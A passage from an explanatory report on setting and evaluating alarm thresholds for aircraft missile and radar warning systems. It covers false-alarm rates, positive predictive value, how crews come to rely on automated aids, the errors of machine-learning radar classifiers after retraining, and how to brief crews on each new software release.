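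The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

Auto GCAS can wait until almost no pilot would still be diving on purpose, and this delay removes most false alarms. It also works from a known ground position. A missile warner cannot rely on the same delay, because flares released at the last moment may be too late, and it has only seconds of data on an object it has not detected before. Developers could more easily borrow the method of finding the limit, by measuring how many needless flare releases or turns crews will tolerate before they switch the system off and making that number a requirement.

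They could also automate the release of flares and leave hard turns to the crew. In the earlier calculations, releasing flares was justified once the chance of a missile reached 0.2 per cent, and a risky hard turn once it reached 2.2 per cent. With the graded system, the dispenser could release flares silently at yellow (a 0.4 per cent chance of a missile), and the crew would hear a tone and turn only at red (33 per cent). The crew would then hear 45 alarms in 10,000 hours instead of 1,019. This would not save any flares, so it would suit a full dispenser better than a nearly empty one.

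Automatic turns have been tested in flight. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relays a report that the experimental X-62A jet, with test pilots aboard, used artificial intelligence to evade a simulated missile. Before such an aircraft could enter service, its developers would also need to know how often it would turn hard when there was no missile.

### Why 70 per cent accuracy is a poor cut-off

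An automated aid may not be worth using if it is right less than 70 per cent of the time, because people who follow a poor aid can do worse than people with no aid. This often-cited estimate comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, as Schuler and Yang report in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*. Wickens and Colcombe put the limit at about 75 per cent, and add that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it.

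The figure is a useful warning for tasks like those in the experiments, where the events were frequent and people could do the job fairly well alone. It says little about a missile warner, because accuracy is

*bH* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*),

and when *b* is tiny, almost all of the total comes from harmless events. In the fleet with 20 launches in 10,000 hours, the warning system is wrong in 1,001 hours, once for a miss and 1,000 times for a false alarm. Its accuracy is 90 per cent. With the system switched off, only the 20 hours with launches count as errors, so accuracy rises to 99.8 per cent and every missile arrives without warning.

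Counting each of the 100 harmless objects the system examines in an hour would raise its accuracy to 99.9 per cent, although only 2 per cent of its alarms are true.

An aid's accuracy also does not show which kind of error it makes, and the kind of error mattered a great deal in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Even the same aid can lead different users to opposite habits. Schuler and Yang gave 41 students an aid that was right in 80 of 100 trials. The students steered a cursor with a joystick and could switch to another screen to look for threats in photographs. In the first quarter of the session, four students followed more than 90 per cent of alarms without looking at the photographs. By the last quarter, 16 did so, while 15 others followed fewer than 10 per cent of alarms without looking.

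A better test of an aid's worth is to compare crews with and without it in the conditions where they will use it. Even a poor missile warner could help a crew that would otherwise see almost no missiles in time. Contracts should set separate figures for detection and false alarms, and a minimum for the share of true alarms that crews answer in time.

### Signs of a bad setting in service

No trial will settle the threshold permanently, because the enemy, the terrain and the crews' habits all change. Developers kept adjusting Auto GCAS after its main flight tests. According to Edwards Air Force Base, which tests the system, they have made minor changes since 2010 to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisances. A squadron can look for several signs that its own warning system needs adjusting.

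Slower responses are the most direct sign of a cry-wolf effect, but a squadron may go months without a true alarm, leaving no responses to measure. Instructors can add simulated alarms to training flights without telling the crew, then record the share of responses that came in time. If crews are slow even where false alarms are rare, the problem may be the warning tone rather than the threshold.

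*Muted alarms* are harder to explain away. Crews may turn down the volume, set the dispenser to manual or disconnect the missile detector from the dispenser. They may not report this, so maintainers should check switch positions in the recorded flight data. One crew may do it out of preference or because its set is faulty. If half the squadron does it, the detection rate from range tests no longer shows how well the system protects them.

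*Rapid loss of flares* shows up in the supply records. With automatic release and one false alarm in ten hours, a squadron that flies 1,000 hours a month should expect about 100 needless releases, and chance alone would seldom take the number below 80 or above 120. A monthly total of 160 would be a reason to map where the releases happened. If most happened near one industrial site, a new route or a local software change may be better than a higher threshold, which would reduce detection everywhere.

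*Constant checking*, which can look like good discipline, becomes a problem when crews look outside before every response to a missile alarm, or when radar warnings keep drawing them away from flying and searching for targets. Eye-tracking in a simulator can measure this, as can counting the radio calls that ask a wingman to confirm a warning. Checking during alarms suggests that false alarms are the cause, while checking when the system is silent more often suggests that misses are.

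Crews complain less about a threshold that is too high than about one that is too low, because a quiet system is pleasant to fly with. The signs of a threshold that is too high are launches that crews or ground troops saw but the system did not report, and flares that crews released by hand before any alarm. One confirmed miss is weak evidence about the detection rate, but it justifies replaying the recorded sensor data at a lower threshold to see whether the system would have detected the missile and how many more false alarms the crews would have heard.

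## Judging threat warnings made by AI

An engineer who raises a warning system's threshold can expect fewer false alarms and more misses. The effects of retraining a system that uses machine learning are harder to foresee. Such a system contains a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled recordings of radar signals how to identify new ones. Training it on one more radar can unintentionally change how it identifies other radars, and a crew may fly for a long time before noticing.

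### Which combat aircraft use machine learning

Most public accounts come from manufacturers and describe trials, orders and development work. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced an F-35 test flight at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, in which a machine-learning model identified radars with ambiguous signals and showed the results on the pilot's display. Engineers then labelled the new signals with an automated tool, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the pilot also saw the existing system's identifications. The time from collecting the data to reloading the aircraft is unknown.

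The F-16 has flown with a similar addition to its radar warning receiver. RTX (2025), Raytheon's parent company, reported successful flights in Arizona in December 2024 with CADS, a processor that runs machine-learning software alongside an existing receiver. DefenseScoop's *Raytheon ready to add AI-enabled radar warning receiver to fighter jets* (2025) identifies the receiver as the ALR-69A, the type that gave C-130 crews a confusing display in 2008, and reports six laboratory tests and five flight tests. CADS works in parallel with the mission data file, the receiver's library. Raytheon says CADS also ranks threats, so that a pilot facing a hundred signals knows which matter most. The company expected the Air Force to start buying CADS in 2025, but that forecast doesn't establish that squadrons have it.

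In June 2025 the US Navy ordered 30 processing units for its EA-18G Growler, a jet that jams enemy radars, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy contracts with Boeing for EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) avionics upgrades* (2025). Janes' *USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack* (2025) describes the unit as using machine learning against unknown radars, as part of an upgrade still in development that February. The unit is for jamming rather than warning the crew, but it has to interpret a signal before it can jam the radar. Defense One (2026) reports only that AI is "said to be" a growing part of the Growler's jamming.

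Germany plans to put Cirra, machine-learning software from the defence company Helsing, in 15 Eurofighters, which Breaking Defense (2024) describes as replacements for Tornados retiring in 2030. Scott (2026), in *Saab Receives Two Contracts to Supply Arexis for Luftwaffe Eurofighters*, says Cirra is intended to characterise radars almost instantly, including unknown ones, and to locate them very accurately. ASDNews' *Saab Receives Approval for Arexis Order* (2025) reports official approval of the roughly €258 million order that includes the AI. The software still has to be integrated into the aircraft, and the companies plan three years for that work, according to Military Embedded Systems.

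The Air Force is fitting more F-15s with EPAWSS, a new warning and jamming suite. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force launches EPAWSS Speedline to Accelerate F-15E Modernization* announced a dedicated installation line, due to receive its first aircraft in June 2026. But in April 2024 FlightGlobal reported that BAE Systems was still working on adding machine learning to the suite, so an F-15 with EPAWSS may not have a machine-learning classifier.

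None of these accounts shows that a combat squadron depends on machine learning for its warnings in routine service, and none gives a detection rate or false-alarm rate. They all concern radar signals rather than missile plumes.

### How a classifier's errors differ from a library's

When a fixed library fails, the pilot can usually see that it has. On patrols along NATO's eastern border in 2022, F-35 pilots encountered a radar that intelligence had identified as part of a Russian SA-20 missile battery. Trevithick recounts that the aircraft flagged the signal but could not identify it, possibly because the battery was using a wartime mode missing from the library. Specialists later updated the data.

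A classifier can misidentify an unfamiliar radar as a known type with high confidence. Many classifiers calculate a score for each type of radar they have learned, then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a new radar's signal scores 6 for type A, 2 for type B and 1 for type C. The usual conversion raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 403, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each result by the total, which gives type A 98 per cent. This means only that the signal resembles A much more than it resembles B or C, and the radar may be none of the three.

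Engineers can reduce this error by having the classifier label a signal "unknown" unless it closely enough resembles a known type. This adds another threshold, which can be so strict that familiar radars are labelled unknown or so loose that new ones are misidentified. Showing the pilot the percentage is a form of graded alarm, and since people tend to reduce grades to a yes or no, many pilots would probably treat 98 per cent as certain.

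A classifier may also fail on a whole class of cases. An engineer can check a threat library to see which radars are missing, but there is no similar list of a classifier's weak points. If all the training recordings of one radar came from aircraft flying high, the classifier might fail when a helicopter meets the same radar low among hills, where reflections distort the pulses. Testers can find such a gap only by examining results separately for each radar and each set of conditions.

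Every aircraft with the same software release would share the gap. Asking a wingman to confirm a warning is therefore a poor cross-check, because two copies of a classifier that receive similar signals will usually produce the same result. The F-35 trial's pairing of a library with a classifier was better, since the two tend to fail on different signals. However, both depend on the same antennas, and a pilot still has to know which to believe when they disagree. Suppose they disagreed 50 times in tests about one type of radar, and the classifier was right 40 times. A pilot with no time to investigate should follow the classifier for that radar, even if the library is better for others.

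### What retraining can change

An engineer can usually correct one entry in a library without affecting signals that match only other entries. A classifier uses the same set of numbers to recognize every type, so training it on new examples can move the boundaries between types it was already trained to recognize. The next table gives invented results from replaying the same recordings, which include 200 encounters with hostile radars, through an old release and a retrained one.

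| Radar | Encounters | Detected (old → new) | False alarms (old → new) | PPV (old → new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile | 120 | 108 → 118 | 20 → 6 | 84% → 95% |
| Short-range missile | 60 | 54 → 58 | 20 → 50 | 73% → 54% |
| Anti-aircraft gun | 20 | 18 → 6 | 20 → 4 | 47% → 60% |
| All types | 200 | 180 → 182 | 60 → 60 | 75% → 75% |

The totals have hardly changed, but nearly half of the warnings of short-range missile radars are now false, and the receiver misses 14 of 20 gun radars instead of two.

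Whether the new release is better depends on which squadron uses it. It detects 14 more missile radars than the old release and 12 fewer gun radars. If false alarms are ignored and all missile radars matter equally, it is an improvement unless detecting a gun radar is worth more than about 1.2 times (14/12) as much as detecting a missile radar. A fighter squadron that flies too high for guns to reach should probably install it, but a low-flying helicopter squadron should probably keep the old release until engineers fix the fault.

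Replaying the same recordings through both releases also makes small samples more useful. Suppose the six gun radars that the new release detected were among the 18 that the old one detected. Twelve results then changed, all for the worse. If the releases were equally good, twelve changes would all be for the worse only about once in 4,000 times, so even 20 encounters give strong evidence of a fault.

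Showing that a release is good enough takes more recordings than showing that it has become worse. By the earlier calculation, a tester needs 59 detections in 59 trials to support a detection rate above 95 per cent. Testing a classifier on 50 types of radar therefore takes 2,950 recorded encounters, assuming every type passes. A laboratory can replay recordings much faster than an aircraft can fly trials, provided somebody has collected them. Lockheed Martin reported that retraining took minutes, but it described no test of whether the retrained model still recognised the radars it could identify before.

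### Errors in identity, intent and priority

A system that ranks threats has to identify each radar, determine what its operators are doing and select the threat the crew should deal with first. It can get any of these wrong. The next table gives invented results for 100 warnings of each type, all caused by real hostile radars. Each wrong warning appears once, under its main fault.

| Warning shown | Correct in every respect | Wrong identity | Wrong intent | Wrong priority |
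|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile radar | 80 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Short-range missile radar | 80 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Anti-aircraft gun radar | 80 | 1 | 2 | 17 |

A tester who counted hits and misses would score all 300 warnings as hits. One who counted every mistake would get an error rate of 20 per cent for each of the three types of warning and might conclude that they were equally good.

The effect of a wrong warning on the crew depends on the type of radar. When the system warns of a long-range missile radar, its usual mistake is to misidentify the radar, so the crew may choose jamming that doesn't work on it. With short-range missile radars, the display may show a radar as searching when it is already guiding a missile, which can lose the aircraft. It may also show a searching radar as guiding a missile, which usually leads to a needless turn, so testers should count the two errors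 separately. The system identifies gun radars correctly but ranks them too low on the threat list, and a busy crew may deal with them too late.

Testing an AI's warnings about enemy intent is easiest on a range, where the testers control the radars and can record when each one starts tracking. In combat, enemy operators may switch a radar from searching to tracking without meaning to fire, and nobody on the aircraft can find out whether they meant to.

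Testers need to define priority before they can judge whether a system has ranked threats correctly. They could rank threats by how soon each could hit the aircraft, then count how often the display put the most urgent one first. They would have to agree on the rule before the trial. Otherwise, they might judge the system by whether its ranking looked sensible once they knew which radar had fired.

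### Telling people which way an aid errs

If errors vary by type and change with each release, the obvious remedy is to tell the crew. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such information changes behaviour. Seventy people at a Canadian university searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. An automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. Each participant used the aid at two settings, with 100 images per setting, and half of the images contained a mine.

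| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines detected | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms on images without a mine | 6 of 50 (12%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| PPV | 87% | 79% |
| NPV | 80% | 88% |

The aid was right on 83 per cent of images at both settings, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.00. Only the balance between false alarms and misses changed. The researchers told half of the participants which setting they had and what false-alarm rate to expect. Participants got no feedback on individual answers during these trials.

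Participants who had no information about the setting reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms. Their response bias, a measure of reluctance to report a mine, fell from 1.12 to 1.01. It hardly changed among informed participants, going from 1.12 to 1.09. Informed participants also trusted the aid more.

But the information did not help people tell mines from other objects, and apparently the aid did not either. Participants were right on 70 per cent of images in their first session without the aid and 84 per cent in their second, after practice, compared with 81 and 82 per cent at the aid's two settings. An aid has little to offer practised users if it is no better than they are and makes errors they could have avoided.

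The published briefing script also misstated the false-alarm rates. It gave them as 24 and 12 per cent "of the trials", but these were shares of the images without a mine. As shares of all images, the rates were 12 and 6 per cent. In the order printed, the script also said that the setting with more false alarms might detect fewer mines, when it detected more. This may be a printing error, but if participants heard it that way, the experiment measured the effect of a partly wrong briefing.

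The main lesson for aircrew is that people can keep their behaviour steady when they know an aid's errors have shifted. The experiment can't show how much a briefing would help with a missile warner whose PPV is 2 per cent, because participants never used an aid with a PPV below 79 per cent and weren't flying an aircraft.

Greater trust is a poor measure of whether a briefing has worked, because a crew can trust a warning that it should doubt. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted an AI's correct advice and rejected its wrong advice. Explanations and other aids had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so a service should test its briefings on crews.

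### What tiredness and danger do to people's judgement

Aircrew may also judge the same system differently at different times. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 US service members formally trained to search sonar scans for threats. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did four search sessions, the last three with an aid that highlighted possible threats and behaved the same way throughout.

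Detection remained stable across the aided sessions as people grew tired, but their trust in the aid fell and their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. The experiment can't show that the aid protected them from fatigue, because the only unaided session took place while they were alert.

The loss of trust is probably relevant to pilots on long missions, although nobody in the study was flying. If a crew complains about a new release after a ten-hour sortie, tiredness may be part of the reason, so recorded data would be better evidence of a fault than the complaint. A tired pilot who feels sure that a warning is false also has less reason to act on that feeling.

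How bad a miss seems can depend on factors unrelated to the AI's performance. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants image sequences in which a simulated AI had highlighted pedestrians near railway tracks, sometimes missing one. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, having been told that its only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. Even so, where the pedestrians stood relative to the tracks affected the ratings more than any other factor, including how visible a missed person was.

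Pilots might rate a radar warning receiver more harshly for missing a nearby missile battery than for missing the same type of battery far away. If the receiver only identifies radars, such ratings would give engineers a distorted picture of its error rate. But if a system ranks threats, the pilots would be right to judge the nearby miss more harshly, because weighing danger is part of the system's task. A questionnaire should include separate questions on whether the system detected the threat, identified it correctly and gave it the right priority.

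Müller's participants evaluated the AI from still images and did not have to act on its output. The results are therefore better evidence of how crews will describe a system's faults than of how they will respond to its alarms.

### How many alarms it takes to learn a new error rate

Without a good briefing, crews have to learn how far to believe a release from the alarms they hear. Suppose the PPV for one type of threat has risen from 0.3 to 0.6. A common statistical standard is a test that wrongly reports a rise no more than 5 per cent of the time and detects a real one 80 per cent of the time. With *p*₀ as the old PPV and *p*₁ as the new one, the number of alarms needed is approximately

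*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5 and 80 per cent. This gives about 15 alarms. In practice, the crew would conclude that the PPV had risen if at least eight of the 15 were true. That would happen 5 per cent of the time if the PPV were still 0.3, and 79 per cent of the time if it were 0.6.

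Detecting a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 takes slightly longer, 19 alarms by an exact calculation. Smaller changes take much longer.

| Change in PPV | Alarms needed, with the truth of each known |
|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | About 15 |
| 30% to 45% | About 60 |
| 2% to 4% | More than 400 |

An alarm counts towards these totals only if the crew later finds out whether it was true. The flying time required is therefore

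hours = alarms needed / (alarms per hour × share whose truth becomes known).

If the system gives one alarm every ten flight hours, and the truth is known for one alarm in five, it takes 750 flight hours to collect 15 usable alarms. A pilot who flies 250 hours a year would need three years, while a squadron that flies 1,000 hours a month and pools its records would need about three weeks.

In combat, it is seldom possible to confirm whether a warning was true. After a radar warning, the enemy may switch the radar off or move it before anyone can check, and a crew that survives after a missile warning may never learn whether the warning was true. Recorded signals can settle some cases, but analysts need time to examine them.

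The alarms that crews can check may be unrepresentative. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true, and crews can verify 60 per cent of the true ones, perhaps because somebody saw a launch, but only 20 per cent of the false ones. They will have verified 18 true alarms and 14 false ones, so the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) will appear to be 56 per cent instead of 30. Checking more alarms in this way would not correct the error, and could make crews more confident in the wrong figure.

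A new software release can then make the old alarms irrelevant. If the squadron with 20 usable alarms a month received an update every two weeks, it would collect only nine or ten alarms between updates, or about three for each of three types of threat if they were spread evenly. Janes reports that the Growler's software is already moving from releases every two years to smaller, more frequent ones. If engineers retrained a classifier between flights, as they did in the F-35 trial, crews would have almost no chance to learn its errors from experience.

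An update does not have to restart the count for every type, though. If the replayed recordings show that a release handles long-range missile radars as before, what crews have learned about those warnings still applies. Comparing releases type by type therefore helps crews as well as engineers, because it shows crews which past experience they can still use.

### What to tell a crew with each release

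A crew needs to know about a change if it affects whether they should respond to a warning, check it first or rely on the absence of one. An overall accuracy figure doesn't help with any of these decisions, and in the retraining example it would have hidden both of the changes that mattered.

The PPV for short-range missile radars fell from 73 to 54 per cent. The crew should still make a defensive turn, because in the earlier example a turn was worthwhile whenever the chance of a threat exceeded 2.2 per cent. Firing at the radar when friendly batteries are nearby requires a probability of at least 50 per cent. The test included only 108 warnings, so the true PPV could be anywhere from about 44 to 63 per cent, and the crew should get confirmation before firing.

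For gun radars, the new release mainly makes silence from the warning receiver weaker evidence that no radar is active. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an active gun radar along a route. Silence reduced that chance to about 0.5 per cent with the old release, but reduces it only to about 3.6 per cent with the new one. A crew that would avoid the route without a warning receiver should therefore probably avoid it even when the receiver is silent.

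| Warning | What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile radar | Slightly more reliable | Respond as before |
| Short-range missile radar | About 5 in 10 warnings true, down from 7 in 10 | Defend as before, but get confirmation before firing |
| Anti-aircraft gun radar | Misses 14 in 20, up from 2 in 20 | Respond to warnings, but do not treat silence as safe |

Each count should make clear what is being counted. "Five in ten warnings are true" is harder to misread than "a 24 per cent false-alarm rate", which even the mine-detection script applied to the wrong total. The counts should also fit the mission, so the squadron has to recalculate the positive predictive values (PPVs) for the mix of radars it expects to meet.

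If testers know what triggers the false warnings, the briefing should name it. If most of the false short-range warnings come from one type of ship's radar, a crew flying inland can largely ignore the change, while a crew on the coast can look for the ship. The briefing should also state the conditions in which the testers tried the release and the number of encounters. A crew flying over a city would know to be careful if they read "detected 5 out of 5, all over desert", but not if they read only "100 per cent".

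Sometimes a new radar will be so dangerous that a squadron has to install a release before anyone has retested the older radar types. The crew should then be told that the release recognises the new radar, but that nobody knows whether it still recognises the others. Keeping the previous system's identifications on the display, as in the F-35 trial, would let the crew compare them with the new ones until the tests are finished.
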